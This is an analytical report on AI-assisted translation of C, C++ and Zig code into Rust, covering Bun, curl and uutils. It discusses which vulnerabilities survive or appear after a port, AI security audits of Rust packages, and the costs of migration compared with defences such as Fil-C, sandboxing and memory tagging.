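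Kling, Sumner and ast-grep's developer all began with a close copy of the old code and left improvements for later. A close copy is easier to compare with the original, and people who knew the old code can find their way around the new. Sumner thinks anyone who understands the Zig will understand the Rust. TRACTOR has almost the opposite goal, which is to produce code like a skilled Rust developer's. In *Rewriting the world in Rust*, Bitfield Consulting calls translation only the start of a long process of re-engineering a program until it is sound, and expects AI's speed at the first step to save little overall. That seems too pessimistic, since Bun had bounds checks and automatic memory cleanup from the first day, but it is a fair warning about the unsafe code that remains.

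These accounts come mostly from the people who did the ports, some of whom work for companies that sell coding agents. People whose ports failed have less reason to write about them, so the successes show what is possible under good conditions, not how often an attempt will work. Neglected C libraries, which may have the most memory flaws to remove, often have neither thorough tests nor a maintainer with time to supervise a port.

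### What stands in the way of adoption

Many C maintainers don't know Rust. Prossimo, an initiative to make critical internet software memory-safe, chose curl partly to see what would happen when it brought Rust libraries into a C project whose maintainers couldn't read or write Rust. Prossimo's idea was that the maintainers could use a Rust library through a C interface without having to learn the language. Maćkowski and Grzelak list the attempt to connect curl to hyper, a Rust networking library, among the projects that stalled.

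AI may make Rust easier to learn. Matsakis (2026) argues in *RIIIR* that an AI assistant combined with Rust's strict compiler gets programmers past the usual difficulties. Ladybird needed this less because many of its contributors already knew Rust. An assistant can explain the code and suggest a fix to a maintainer who doesn't know Rust, but the maintainer still has to decide whether to release that fix to millions of users.

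Build systems cause trouble too. Zig compiled Bun as a single unit, while Sumner wanted to divide the Rust into about 100 crates (packages that the compiler handles separately) to speed up compilation. Crates can't depend on one another in a circle, and Bun's code had many circular dependencies, so agents had to move code before anything would compile. Kelley points out that Sumner gives no compile times for the new version. Slow builds would delay Bun's developers every day. For comparison, the Zig compiler, at about 600,000 lines, takes 16 seconds to build from scratch and 90 milliseconds after a small edit.

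Adding Rust to a C project also means that everyone who builds it from source needs a second compiler that supports their hardware. Maćkowski and Grzelak count platform support and the size of the finished program among the practical obstacles. Both matter for a program like curl, which runs in cars and household appliances as well as on servers. Size needn't be a problem on larger machines, since Bun's program shrank by up to 17% on Linux and Windows, partly through improvements unrelated to Rust.

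A library also has to keep its interface stable, including any raw C pointers that other programs pass to it. Bun and the Copilot runtime were easier to migrate because most of their users write JavaScript or type commands and never see how the program stores its data. Most of the C libraries that governments worry about can't change how they store data as freely.

Finally, a program may remain a mixture of languages long after the port. About 20% of Bun's own code was C++ before the port. Bun also embeds large C and C++ libraries, including the engine that runs its users' JavaScript and the database SQLite, and Sumner intends to keep using them. Memory flaws in those libraries can still affect Bun, and its developers now have to understand Rust, C++ and the rules for passing data between them.

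## Which weaknesses survive a move to Rust, and which does it add?

A program migrated from C to Rust can keep its logic flaws and gain new ones. It may crash on input that the C version handled, and it can still have memory flaws in unsafe Rust or at the foreign function interface (FFI). Most of these weaknesses give an attacker less than a memory flaw in C would, but some are just as serious.

### Logic flaws from the old program

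A faithful translation copies the original's logic, including its mistakes, and a more accurate translator would copy them more reliably. Stenberg therefore thinks a Rust version of curl would still have had 67 of the project's 81 vulnerabilities. In the Linux camera parser that Runtime Verification translated, both the C and Rust versions recorded a size of zero for a very large picture.

Wallach adds that rewriting all of the world's C and C++ would still leave timing attacks such as Meltdown and Spectre, which exploit how processors work.

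### The audit of Ubuntu's Rust utilities

Rewriting can also introduce logic flaws. The best-documented examples come from uutils, the Rust version of the GNU core utilities. Canonical made uutils the default in Ubuntu 25.10 so that people would test it before the long-term support release, 26.04. Canonical's own review raised serious concerns, so it hired the security firm Zellic to examine the code, according to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*.

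In December 2025 and January 2026, Zellic examined the rust-coreutils tools that matter most for security and reported 73 findings. It rated seven critical, 11 high, 29 medium and 26 low, according to the summary quoted in *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026). In February and March, it examined the remaining tools, found 40 more problems and proposed 30 fixes. The uutils developers had fixed most of the 113 problems by version 0.8.0.

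Canonical disclosed 44 CVEs in uutils in April 2026, most of them from the audit. *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, by the Rust consultancy corrode, reports no buffer overflows, uses after free or reads of uninitialised memory among them. An audit can't prove that uutils has no such bugs, but GNU's release notes for 2021 to 2026 include at least eight cases in which one of the C tools read or wrote outside its memory.

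Only one of those eight has a CVE number in corrode's list. Counting CVEs would therefore make the C tools look much safer than the Rust ones, but part of the difference is that Zellic spent months searching the Rust code.

Many of the 44 CVEs describe differences from GNU's behaviour that could affect scripts. `kill`, which stops programs, interpreted one ambiguous argument differently and could stop every program the user could see. `comm`, which compares two files, silently damaged any data that wasn't valid UTF-8 because it converted raw bytes to Rust's text type. `chmod` and `chown`, which change files' permissions and owners, reported success on a group of files if the last change worked, even if earlier ones had failed. A script that relied on that report could leave private files exposed.

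uutils now runs GNU's own test suite to catch such differences. Its volunteers wrote these tools directly in Rust, so the audit can't show how often an AI translator would make the same mistakes. A translator that follows the C line by line should preserve more of GNU's behaviour, along with more of its bugs.

AI translators do introduce logic flaws, though. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* compares versions of seven GNU utilities, and one of its examples is a function that recognises `.` and `..`, the names for the current folder and its parent. c2rust's version recognises both, but the version that a language model cleaned up, as printed in the study, recognises only `.`. A program that relied on the function to skip the parent folder would no longer skip it. The study discusses this function for a different reason and doesn't mention the mistake.

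### Checking a file and then using it

The largest group of flaws in the audit involves a race over file names. A program makes one request to check a file and a second to act on the file with the same name. The operating system looks up the name each time. Another user who can write to the folder may be able to make the name point to a different file between the two requests. A program with administrator's privileges might then overwrite a file that the other user had no right to change.

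Rust's ownership rules can't prevent file-system races, in which another program changes what a file name refers to after the first program has checked it but before it uses it. The rules cover the program's memory, not the file system. The usual defence is to open the file or its folder once and do everything through the resulting handle, which keeps referring to the same file or folder even if the name later points to something else.

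Rust may even make the mistake more likely. The most convenient functions in its standard library take a file name and look it up on every call. C programmers more naturally use functions that work through a handle, so corrode considers these races in some ways easier to avoid in C. Rust has handle-based functions too, but they are less prominent.

This is a problem for translators that aim for idiomatic Rust. *Code Quality Analysis* recommends replacing direct requests to the operating system with high-level Rust functions where possible. That is sound advice for its example, which moves around in a file the program has already opened. But a translator that treated every file operation this way could remove a protection the C programmers had added on purpose. The new code might contain less unsafe Rust and still pass every test, because ordinary tests don't have another user changing the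 files while the program runs.

Canonical kept GNU's `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in Ubuntu 26.04 because of these races (Funk, 2026, *uutils coreutils CVEs*). In late November 2026, RustSec, a database of security advisories for Rust packages, listed several related flaws in sequoia-net and openpgp-cert-d, which handle encryption certificates. When writing a file, these packages could follow a link and damage a different file.

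### Crashes that deny service

A panic is a new weakness if the old program handled the same input correctly. Bun's port introduced one. The Zig version could read text stored in two-byte units even if the data had an odd number of bytes, because it ignored the last byte. The Rust function that replaced this code panicked on such data, which stopped the whole process. Sumner reports that the team restored the old behaviour.

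uutils had a similar flaw in `sort`. Linux allows file names that aren't valid UTF-8, and GNU's `sort` accepts them in a list of files to read. The Rust version required valid text and panicked at the first name that wasn't. If `sort` runs as part of a nightly job, one badly named file could stop the job.

Such a crash can affect many people at once. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had an outage in November 2025 that Wallach attributes to a call to `unwrap()`. This Rust function takes the contents out of a value that may be empty, and panics if it is. Programmers use it when they are sure the contents will be there. Wallach compares the mistake to following a null pointer in C, which usually crashes the program too, so Rust doesn't necessarily make this kind of outage more common.

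Translators can add panics that the C version didn't have. In *Code Quality Analysis*, the AI translator TranslationGym rewrote a function that resizes a block of memory. The new version panics if the requested size is zero, although the model wrote in a comment on that line that the result should be empty.

Clippy gave no warnings about panics in any of the translations, while GPT-4o flagged many, including some in the versions written by people. Clippy has checks for operations that can panic, and corrode recommends turning them on and having the program return an error instead. A team could do this after a translation without changing the rest of the design.

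An attacker can also exhaust a program's memory without making it panic. RustSec's November advisories include one for sequoia-net, which stored downloads in memory with no size limit. Rust's rules don't prevent this because they don't limit how much memory a program can allocate.

### Memory flaws in unsafe Rust

Memory flaws in Rust often start with a mistake in safe code. jxl-grid, part of a Rust decoder for JPEG XL images, calculated a length that could overflow on 32-bit machines for large enough images. Unsafe code then relied on that length without the bounds check that safe Rust would have made, so the decoder could write outside its memory. Reviewers who read only the unsafe sections might miss such a flaw, because the faulty calculation can be in safe code.

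Rust's automatic cleanup can also cause memory errors at the FFI. An AI reviewer caught one in Bun's port from Zig. Rust would have freed a block of memory as soon as a function had finished with it, even though a C library was still using the block, and a later step would have freed it again. Zig frees memory only where the programmer writes an instruction to do so, so a literal reading of the old code did not reveal the problem, and the Rust compiler did not flag it.

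A translator can also hide a danger that the old code made visible. The function that failed to handle `..` takes a raw C pointer. c2rust had marked the whole function unsafe, so programmers calling it knew they had to supply a valid address. The language model moved the marker inside the function, which reduced the amount of unsafe code but hid this requirement from callers. The program was no safer, because safe code could now pass a bad address and cause undefined behaviour. Rust programmers call such a function unsound.

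Bun shows how much a rewrite can gain even if it keeps thousands of unsafe blocks. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 of them. It estimated that an eight-step clean-up could make about 9,300 safe and leave about 4,000. In July Sumner still counted about 13,000 uses of the `unsafe` keyword, so most of the clean-up remained.

These blocks contain about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust, and 78% of them are a single line, such as a call to a C library. If we pessimistically assume that the 27,000 lines have memory flaws at the rate Vander Stoep gives for Android's C and C++ (1,000 per million lines), they would contain about 27. At the same rate, the original 535,000 lines of Zig would have contained about 535.

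Nobody has measured either rate for Bun, so these numbers only show the scale of the possible gain. They leave out flaws that begin in safe code but cause damage in an unsafe block, as in jxl-grid, and the C and C++ libraries that Bun embeds, which the port didn't change. The first step of the planned clean-up was to repair unsound functions, which wouldn't reduce the number of unsafe blocks, so a team that tried only to lower that number might put off the most urgent repairs.

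Sumner's team has run 11 rounds of AI security review since the merge, and it fuzzes every parser continuously. By July the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, which had led to about 15 proposed fixes. The team also runs a growing part of the code under Miri, an interpreter that runs Rust code slowly and reports when the code breaks the language's rules.

### What AI audits of Rust code have found

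In *The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code*, Sergey Davidoff (2026), who leads the Rust project's Secure Code Working Group, describes asking GPT-5.5 to look for memory flaws in widely used Rust packages. He used only OpenAI's Codex agent and a prompt. The model had to write a small test that triggered each suspected flaw. If Miri reported a violation when the test ran, Davidoff could send the maintainers proof of a real bug. Otherwise, he discarded the finding.

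Miri can't run C code and supports only some requests to the operating system. Where Miri couldn't be used, Davidoff used sanitizers, which miss more flaws. Flaws at the foreign function interface (FFI) are therefore harder to confirm than flaws in pure Rust.

Davidoff reported dozens of issues but none he considered truly devastating. The most serious was the one in jxl-grid. He had fuzzed that package before and missed the bug, because triggering it requires a 32-bit machine and a very large image. Firefox and Chromium are adopting a different Rust decoder for the same format, and his audit found no issues in it.

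In *rust-in-peace*, Sergey Gordeychik, posting as Sergei G (2026), described a system of AI agents that looks for any kind of vulnerability in Rust projects. The system discards or downgrades any suspected flaw that it can't reproduce by running the real code. By 6 August it had reproduced 63 flaws, and Gordeychik had sent 71 reports to maintainers, who had fixed or otherwise resolved 33. Two of the bugs were in Chromium's Rust code for images, and six were in Codex itself.

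The 63 findings include panics, inputs that make a program do a huge amount of work, unsound code, and ordinary logic flaws. In some, a number lost part of its value when the program stored it in a smaller type, and unsafe code then used the result. Gordeychik doesn't say how many findings belong to each kind, so we can't tell from them what share of flaws in Rust programs are memory flaws.

The Rust Foundation hired an engineer to do similar work for the whole Rust community. In June 2026 he began scanning more than 200 important packages, and many of the resulting reports described valid bugs, according to the foundation's *My First Month as AI Security Engineer in Residence*. The foundation had created the post partly because AI tools also produce plausible but worthless reports, which take maintainers hours to sort out (*An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem*).

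None of these audits gives a rate of flaws per line, so they are hard to compare with AI scans of C and C++. Still, comparing Perfetto with Davidoff's search suggests that memory flaws may be less common in Rust. One scan of Perfetto found 15 in a single C++ library, while Davidoff's search found dozens across many Rust packages, using a tool that could confirm very subtle violations.

Gordeychik also warns about dependencies. A Rust program often uses packages that use other packages, and several of the bugs he discusses were two or three layers below the program they affected. A fix reaches users only after each layer has adopted it. When Canonical announced the results of its audit, a user on its forum counted 523 packages in uutils's dependency file and asked whether anyone had audited them. A Canonical developer agreed that auditing every package would be one way to find unknown flaws,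 but didn't say that anyone had done it. Replacing a C program that has few dependencies with a Rust program that has hundreds adds a risk that a count of memory flaws doesn't include.

### How serious are the remaining flaws?

Zellic rated 18 of its first 73 findings critical or high, although none was a memory flaw. The worst was in `chroot`, a tool that confines a program to one part of the file system. The Rust version looked up a user's details after entering the confined area, while it still had full privileges. Files inside that area could affect the lookup, so anyone who controlled them could run code with complete control of the machine. GNU's version does the lookup before entering the area, and the uutils developers fixed the flaw by doing the same.

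OSV's *uutils coreutils has an Untrusted Search Path* (2026) rates the severity of this flaw at 7.8 out of 10. PT Security's *PT-2026-55366 · Crates.Io · Jxl-Grid* (2026) rates the memory flaw in jxl-grid slightly lower, at 7.3. A logic flaw in a privileged tool can therefore be more severe than a memory flaw in an image decoder.

The uutils flaws differ from the worst memory flaws in C mainly in how an attacker reaches them. To exploit a race over file names, an attacker usually needs an account on the machine, or a program already running there, and has to wait for a privileged tool to use the right folder. That may never happen on a laptop with one user, but on a shared server the race could turn a limited account into full control. The old FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic's model found let an attacker without an account gain the same control from across a network.

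Debian, another version of Linux, lists several of the uutils flaws as unfixed in its stable releases and has issued no advisory for them, possibly because its security team considers them minor or because few Debian users run uutils. It also lists a flaw found after Zellic's audit, which had reported 113 findings. That flaw is in how the tools apply settings that let a program run with its owner's privileges.

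A crash normally gives an attacker neither data nor control, and the program can often restart. But an attacker who can resend the input that caused the crash can keep a service down. For a pump controller or a power grid, repeated crashes may do as much harm as data theft. Before replacing the C code, teams that run such systems have to decide what the program should do after a panic.

Maintainers have often given crashes and unsound code low priority because turning them into working attacks took an expert a lot of time. Gordeychik argues that AI has greatly reduced that effort, so maintainers should reconsider those priorities, though he doesn't think every minor crash deserves an advisory. His argument applies most strongly to unsound functions. Even if a program doesn't normally call one in a way that causes harm, an attacker with a good model can now search for an input that makes it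 do so.

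## What does migration cost, and would other defences be cheaper?

By late 2026, AI could translate C into Rust for a few cents a line. A full migration costs much more, because people also have to check the new code, get users to adopt it and maintain it for years. The most detailed public budget comes to about a dollar a line. At that price, rewriting looks like good value for code that still has many memory flaws, but some other defences cost less and take effect sooner.

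### From $1,000 a line to less than a cent

Wallach cites an unsourced industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. The Great Refactor, IFP's proposal to translate open-source libraries with AI, has a budget of $98 million for 100 million lines, or about $1 a line.

Several developers have published what they spent on AI models. Sumner puts Bun's port at about $165,000 for 535,496 lines of Zig, or 31 cents a line. The second curl rewrite cost $8,600, according to its developers. Stenberg counted 185,000 lines of C in the original, which makes the cost about 4.6 cents a line. In Intel's libgit2 experiment, Arvinte and Cornelius had a model translate about 4,600 functions, data structures and variables at an average of 55 cents each. That comes to $2,530 for 112,000 lines, or 2.3 cents a line.

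In the cheapest example, *I Spent $174 Transpiling 12 Open-Source C Projects (28K Lines) to Rust* (Momeu, 2026), an AI agent translated 46 functions and modules, and every translation passed its tests. The cheapest translation, of a search-and-replace function, cost $1.29, and the most expensive, of the signature program SPHINCS+, cost $18.81. Most of the 46 were small pieces of larger programs, so the agent rarely had to handle connections between distant parts of a program.

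| Estimate or project | Total cost | Lines of original code | Cost per line | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate cited by Wallach | $1 trillion | 1 billion | $1,000 | A rewrite, with no breakdown |
| Great Refactor | $98.15 million | 100 million | 98 cents | Staff, AI, grants and outside testing for five years |
| Bun | $165,000 | 535,496 (Zig) | 31 cents | AI translation, review and repair up to the merge |
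| Second curl rewrite | $8,600 | 185,000 | 4.6 cents | AI translation and repair |
| Intel's libgit2 program | $2,530 | 112,000 | 2.3 cents | A translation that compiled but crashed |
| Momeu's 12 projects | $174 | 28,000 | 0.6 cents | AI translation and tests of small pieces |

The estimate of $1,000 a line looks too high for ordinary software, even without AI. IFP budgets $200,000 a year for a Rust engineer, plus 40% for benefits and taxes, for a total of $280,000. At $1,000 a line, that engineer would rewrite 280 lines a year. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew Bun well could have ported it by hand in about a year. At IFP's rate, the port would have cost $840,000, or $1.57 a line.

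The estimate may include far more than programming. Makers of cars and aircraft, for example, have to show that their software meets safety standards, and a new version needs new evidence. Wallach notes that several vendors already offer a version of Rust qualified for cars, and that versions for aircraft, railways and spacecraft are planned. Without a breakdown, the estimate is little help in budgeting for a particular program.

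### What the cents leave out

Intel's migration cost 2.3 cents a line, but the resulting program crashed on one of its main commands. The repairs took $6.50 of AI use and eight hours of a developer's time. At IFP's rate, and assuming 1,800 working hours a year, those hours cost about $1,240, which raises the total to 3.4 cents a line. That is still very cheap, but Intel confirmed identical output for only one command.

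Tests cost extra too. Intel's AI-written tests cost an average of $13.20 per library, or at least 0.4 cents a line, since the libraries had at most 3,500 lines. Momeu found that an agent that only wrote tests produced a set five to six times as thorough, but took proportionally longer. Momeu left out such agents to save time, so the translations cost so little partly because they were tested less.

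Bun's higher price probably reflects how much checking its agents did. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Bun's agents wrote 690 million tokens for a change that added about a million lines of code, or nearly 700 tokens per line. A line of code usually takes ten or twenty tokens. The agents presumably used most of the rest for planning, reviews, repairs and code that they later replaced.

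Bitfield Consulting warns that developers might spend more time reviewing and correcting AI's code than writing much of it themselves would have taken. It cites figures showing that AI completes fewer than 10% of tasks that would take a person over four hours. Bun's AI-assisted port would have taken a team a year by hand, so those figures are out of date, but the warning about review still applies. Sumner couldn't read a million new lines closely, and for a team that insisted on doing so, labour would be most of the cost.

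Migration also creates work for the people who use and maintain the code, which an AI company's bill doesn't include. The maintainer of Perfetto's trace processor explains in *17 bugs in 10 weeks from AI security scanning* why a Rust version is impractical, even though Rust would be the obvious choice for a new program. Hundreds of other tools include the trace processor as a library, and many of their developers have no Rust compiler set up. The maintainer's own team doesn't know Rust, so it would review changes more slowly until it learned.

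Upkeep can be the largest cost. At IFP's rate, one full-time engineer for a library the size of curl costs $1.51 a line every year, more than 30 times what the translation cost. Migration adds this expense only if a second team has to maintain a rival version.

Canonical is funding the Bristol PhD project to reduce the cost and risk of migrating C code to Rust, and UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, is matching its contribution. *Automating C to Rust translation* (2026), which announced the project, points out that old programs contain years of bug fixes and compatibility decisions. A translation tool may copy these cheaply, but somebody has to check that it copied them correctly.

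AI does remove one easily overlooked drawback of migration, the long pause in other development. Sumner says a manual port would have meant a year without new features, bug fixes or security fixes, so the team would never have attempted it.

### The Great Refactor

In the Great Refactor proposal, which IFP published in August 2025, Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry call for a new non-profit to translate 100 million lines of critical open-source code into Rust before 2030. It would be a focused research organisation, a kind that exists for a limited time to solve one technical problem. They considered another DARPA project and a government team, but thought an independent body could hire talented people more easily, accept private money and change course as AI improved.

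The organisation would choose libraries by their popularity, importance to security, state of maintenance and difficulty of translation. Bradley and Sastry would begin with parsers, as Wallach would, and with basic system utilities and code that handles network protocols. They expect to need little new research, because general AI models should soon solve problems that now need specialised translation tools.

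An automatic system would compare each new library with the old one, going beyond ordinary tests and fuzzing. Security and Rust experts would then make the final check. Other staff would work with maintainers and persuade the developers of Linux distributions to adopt the new libraries. Bradley and Sastry would measure success partly by how many people use the libraries and whether maintainers continue to support them.

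The full version of the proposal includes IFP's budget:

| Item | Cost over five years | Per line |
|---|---|---|
| 43 staff | $69.9 million | 70 cents |
| Grants to open-source maintainers | $10 million | 10 cents |
| Rent, legal, travel and other overheads | $8.25 million | 8 cents |
| AI services | $5 million | 5 cents |
| Outside security testing and bug bounties | $5 million | 5 cents |
| Total | $98.15 million | 98 cents |

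The five cents that Bradley and Sastry budgeted for AI is very close to what the curl rewrite cost a year later, so their estimate seems to have been good. They expect to spend the rest of the budget on people.

It may still be too little. Fifteen of the staff are Rust engineers who would validate the translations. Over five years they would have a total of about 135,000 working hours, or five seconds per line. They couldn't read all the code in that time, so the project depends on automatic checks good enough to identify which parts they should read. In Hassnain's results, the translators' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations, which suggests that such checks need a lot of improvement.

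Choosing which libraries to migrate is also difficult. Bradley and Sastry want libraries with few maintainers but enough tests to validate a translation, and neglected libraries often lack good tests. AI can write the missing tests, but they can only show what the C code does. If a library has no active maintainer, nobody can say which of its quirks matter.

The grants wouldn't support maintainers for long. At ten cents a line, a library the size of curl would get $18,500, which would pay for an engineer for less than a month. IFP plans to give grants to only some projects, so those could get more, but the rest would get nothing. After the organisation closes, somebody else would have to pay for upkeep.

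IFP's proposal doesn't seem to have funding yet. IFP suggested that the US government provide $50 million to $75 million over five years and companies such as Google and Microsoft cover 30% to 40% of the total. daily.dev's *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, lists raising the $100 million among the main challenges. A five-year project would have ended after IFP's target date even if it had started at the beginning of 2026.

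Existing grants for memory safety are much smaller. *Four Years of Momentum* (Weber-Mendez and Gran, 2026) announced a $100,000 grant for 2026 from Craig Newmark Philanthropies to the group that runs Prossimo. At a dollar a line, that would pay to migrate about half of curl.

### Would it save $2 billion?

IFP estimates that migrating 100 million lines would save about $2 billion. It assumes that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory flaws, that each costs $3,000 to fix, and that attackers exploit 0.5% of them, at an average cost of $4.8 million per incident. It doesn't say how many vulnerabilities the code contains, but working backwards from the total gives about 100,000, or one for every thousand lines:

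100,000 × 0.70 × ($3,000 + 0.005 × $4,800,000) = 70,000 × $27,000 ≈ $1.9 billion

The 70% figure comes from large products such as Windows and Chrome. If the libraries were like curl, where Stenberg attributes 17.3% of this year's vulnerabilities to memory errors, the saving would fall to 17,300 × $27,000, or about $0.5 billion. If they were like Perfetto's trace processor, where the share was 88%, it would rise to $2.4 billion. IFP wants to migrate neglected libraries, which are probably more like Perfetto, but two projects are too few to be sure.

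The number of flaws is a bigger problem for the estimate. One vulnerability per thousand lines is plausible as a count of all the flaws a program has ever had, and it matches Vander Stoep's figure for memory flaws in Android's C and C++. But that figure comes from historical data, and developers have already fixed many of those flaws. Migration saves money only on flaws that remain. If 10% remain, the saving falls to about $190 million. Under Google's model, in which flaws last 2.5 years on average, only 1.8% would remain in ten-year-old code. The saving would then be about $35 million, roughly a third of the project's cost.

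The AI searches of 2026 suggest that old code contains many more flaws than this model predicts, but nobody has measured how many remain in the libraries IFP has in mind. An AI scan of a sample would cost little and be worth doing before anyone commits $100 million.

Almost 90% of the estimated saving comes from avoided attacks, so the 0.5% figure matters much more than the cost of fixing a flaw. IFP assumes that migration would prevent 350 incidents costing $4.8 million each, but it gives no evidence for the 0.5%. It also expects attackers to turn to other methods, such as tricking people, as memory flaws become rarer, so some of the 350 incidents would still happen in another form.

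The estimate could also be too low, because one flaw can harm many organisations. IFP cites an estimate that cleaning up after Heartbleed cost at least $500 million, five times the project's budget. Preventing one such disaster would justify the project, but an average cost per incident is little help in judging how likely such a disaster is.

IFP's examples of past damage need checking too. CVE-2019-10149, a 2019 flaw in the mail server Exim, let attackers run commands through a specially written email address. IFP describes it as a heap overflow, but it didn't involve memory corruption, so a faithful Rust translation would have kept the flaw.

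Even so, the project could pay for itself under fairly pessimistic assumptions. With curl's share of memory flaws and everything else unchanged, it would break even if attackers exploited only about 0.06% of those flaws. This assumes that the flaws are still there, that users install the new libraries, and that a dollar a line is enough to pay for the work. At $10 a line, again with curl's share, the project would cost twice what it saved.

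### How the alternatives compare

An organisation with money to spend on security has other ways to protect its C and C++:

| Defence | What it stops | Running cost | Protects existing machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Rust | Most memory flaws, except in unsafe sections and behind the FFI | Usually small | Yes, once users install the new version |
| AI bug-finding and patching | Any kind of flaw that the search finds | Continual work for maintainers | Yes, once users install each patch |
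| Bounds checks in C++ libraries | Many buffer overflows | Very small | Yes, after recompiling |
| Fil-C, a memory-safe C compiler | Most buffer overflows and uses after free | Can slow programs several times over | Yes, if the system supports it |
| Sandboxing | The spread of damage from any flaw | Extra memory and delays | Usually |
| Memory tagging | Most overflows between blocks of memory and most uses after free | Some memory and speed | No, it needs new chips |
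| CHERI | Buffer overflows, and uses after free with extra software | Larger pointers | No, it needs new chips and recompiled programs |

### Finding and patching flaws with AI

Perfetto is an example of how little work patching now takes. All 17 real flaws that the AI scanner found have been fixed. For the simple ones, the maintainer gives the report to a coding agent, which writes a fix of 10 to 20 lines in about ten minutes. The maintainer then reviews every line. In one case, the program copied a name into a fixed-size buffer and checked the name's length only in debug builds. The fix replaced the buffer with a C++ string that grows as needed.

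Suppose finding and fixing a flaw like this takes three hours of an engineer's time in all, or about $470 at IFP's rate. The real cost could be quite different, because Google hasn't published what its scans cost. IFP's budget works out at about $1,400 for each of the 70,000 memory flaws it hopes to remove, three times as much. In general, migration is the cheaper way to remove flaws if

cost of migration per line < memory flaws per line × cost of finding and fixing each

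Using IFP's figures of 0.7 memory flaws per thousand lines and $470 per flaw, migration breaks even at 33 cents a line, about what Bun paid for AI. If only a tenth of those flaws remain, the break-even price falls to 3.3 cents a line, which is enough for a raw translation but not for checking and adopting it.

Patching also changes only a small part of a program that users already trust. The same search can find logic flaws, which a faithful translation would copy, so a project that moves to Rust would still have to pay for such searches.

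But the comparison assumes that somebody finds every flaw and a maintainer has time to fix it. Many projects have less help than Perfetto. By April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic's model had found.

Some flaws also need more than a ten-minute fix. One use-after-free in Perfetto happened because an object could outlive the object that owned it. The maintainer could have added a quick patch but instead reorganised which part of the program owned what. They had been meaning to do this for nearly a year, and the security report gave them a reason. A Rust translator would also have had to decide which part owned what.

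Google (2024) reports that its free fuzzing service for open-source projects has helped developers find and fix more than 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 projects. At IFP's figure of $3,000 each, those fixes would have cost about $26 million. But Google now concentrates on preventing new vulnerabilities, because it has found that searching for them has limits.

### Making C and C++ safer

Hardening means adding checks to a program without changing its language. Google has turned on bounds checks in the standard C++ library that its programs use, so an access past the end of a list stops the program instead of corrupting memory. Google reported an average slowdown of about 0.3%, which makes it hard to justify leaving the checks off. A team can add them by recompiling, perhaps after fixing the bugs they reveal.

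The checks cover only code that uses the library's lists and strings, so they don't help with C's raw arrays and pointers. They also do little about use-after-free bugs, which were five of the 15 memory flaws in Perfetto. Google is moving its C++ code away from raw buffer pointers, and says in a post quoted in Slashdot's *What Happened After Google Retrofitted Memory Safety Onto Its C++ Codebase?* (2024) that this could make automatic translation easier later. Hardening can therefore be a step towards migration as well as an alternative to it.

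Older compiler defences are weaker. A stack canary is a secret value that the compiler places just before a function's return address. The program checks the value before returning and stops if it has changed. In Wallach's login program, the ninth letter changes `success` but wouldn't reach a canary, so the check would miss it. Google (2024) adds that such defences use processing time, memory and battery for as long as the product runs, while attackers keep finding ways round them.

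Programmers can also bring some of Rust's rules to their existing language. Bitfield Consulting mentions RCC, a tool that applies Rust-like ownership checks to C++. Sumner's team had planned something similar for Bun, and had already given its Zig code Rust-inspired smart pointers, which keep track of when to free memory. But Sumner came to think this approach would be more awkward than Rust's rules and guarantee nothing. Porting Bun to Rust by hand would have cost far more, but AI made a port affordable, and the team dropped its plan for the Zig code.

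Fil-C, a compiler created by Filip Pizlo, compiles ordinary C and C++ so that every pointer carries hidden information about the block of memory it may use. The program checks this information at each access and stops if the access is outside the block. A garbage collector reclaims memory, and the checks also catch any use of a block after the program has freed it. Many programs need few or no changes, so nobody has to translate them or learn Rust.

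For a neglected C program on a server with processing power to spare, this may be a better choice than a rewrite. It leaves the logic alone, including the quirks users rely on, and it has no unsafe sections to audit. Maintainers can keep writing C. A team could try it in days and return to the ordinary compiler if it caused problems.

Fil-C's main drawback is that it can make programs run several times slower, which would be unacceptable in a video decoder or a phone. Its code also can't be mixed freely with ordinary compiled C, so a team has to recompile the program's libraries too. A memory error still stops the running program, whereas a programmer moving to Rust may notice the mistake during compilation and remove it. For small devices and heavily used code, Rust's speed may justify the cost of translation.

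### Containing the damage with sandboxes

A sandbox restricts what a program can do to the rest of the machine. When recordings come from other people, Perfetto's maintainer recommends running the trace processor in a sandbox, or in a virtual machine for more sensitive uses. Sandboxing works on existing computers and needs no change to the program. It also limits the damage from logic flaws and mistakes in unsafe Rust, so a team that has migrated may still want it.

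However, a sandbox doesn't protect the data inside it. Heartbleed leaked secrets from the memory of the same process that ran OpenSSL, so a sandbox around the whole process wouldn't have helped. Attackers can also try to escape the sandbox, and Wallach notes that Chrome still has security problems despite its sandboxes.

Sandboxes also add overhead every time the program runs. Avoiding that overhead was part of the benefit when Google replaced GIFLIB and some of Chromium's parsers with Rust code. For a busy service, the savings could cover part of the cost of a rewrite. For a program run twice a day, the delay hardly matters and a sandbox is almost certainly cheaper.

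### Memory tagging and CHERI

Memory tagging uses the processor to help protect C programs. Wallach describes the version in Arm's and Apple's chips, which Apple ships in the iPhone 17 and M5 Macs. The system gives each block of memory a four-bit tag and puts the same tag in pointers to that block. If a program uses a pointer to write to memory with a different tag, the processor stops it. After the program frees a block, the system can change the block's tag so that old pointers no longer match.

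Four bits allow 16 tags. If the system assigns them at random, a bad pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the memory it hits, so the processor catches about 94% of such errors. An attack that has to get past two independent checks has a 1 in 256 chance of success. Most failures crash the program, which may alert the defender. This would be a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants to break into many phones unnoticed.

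Tagging also protects large amounts of code at once, including old libraries that nobody will translate. Arvinte and Cornelius recommend Intel's version of tagging for firmware, the low-level software that controls a device's hardware, because safe Rust is often impossible there. Intel has an interest in this advice because it sells chips, but the reason is sound.

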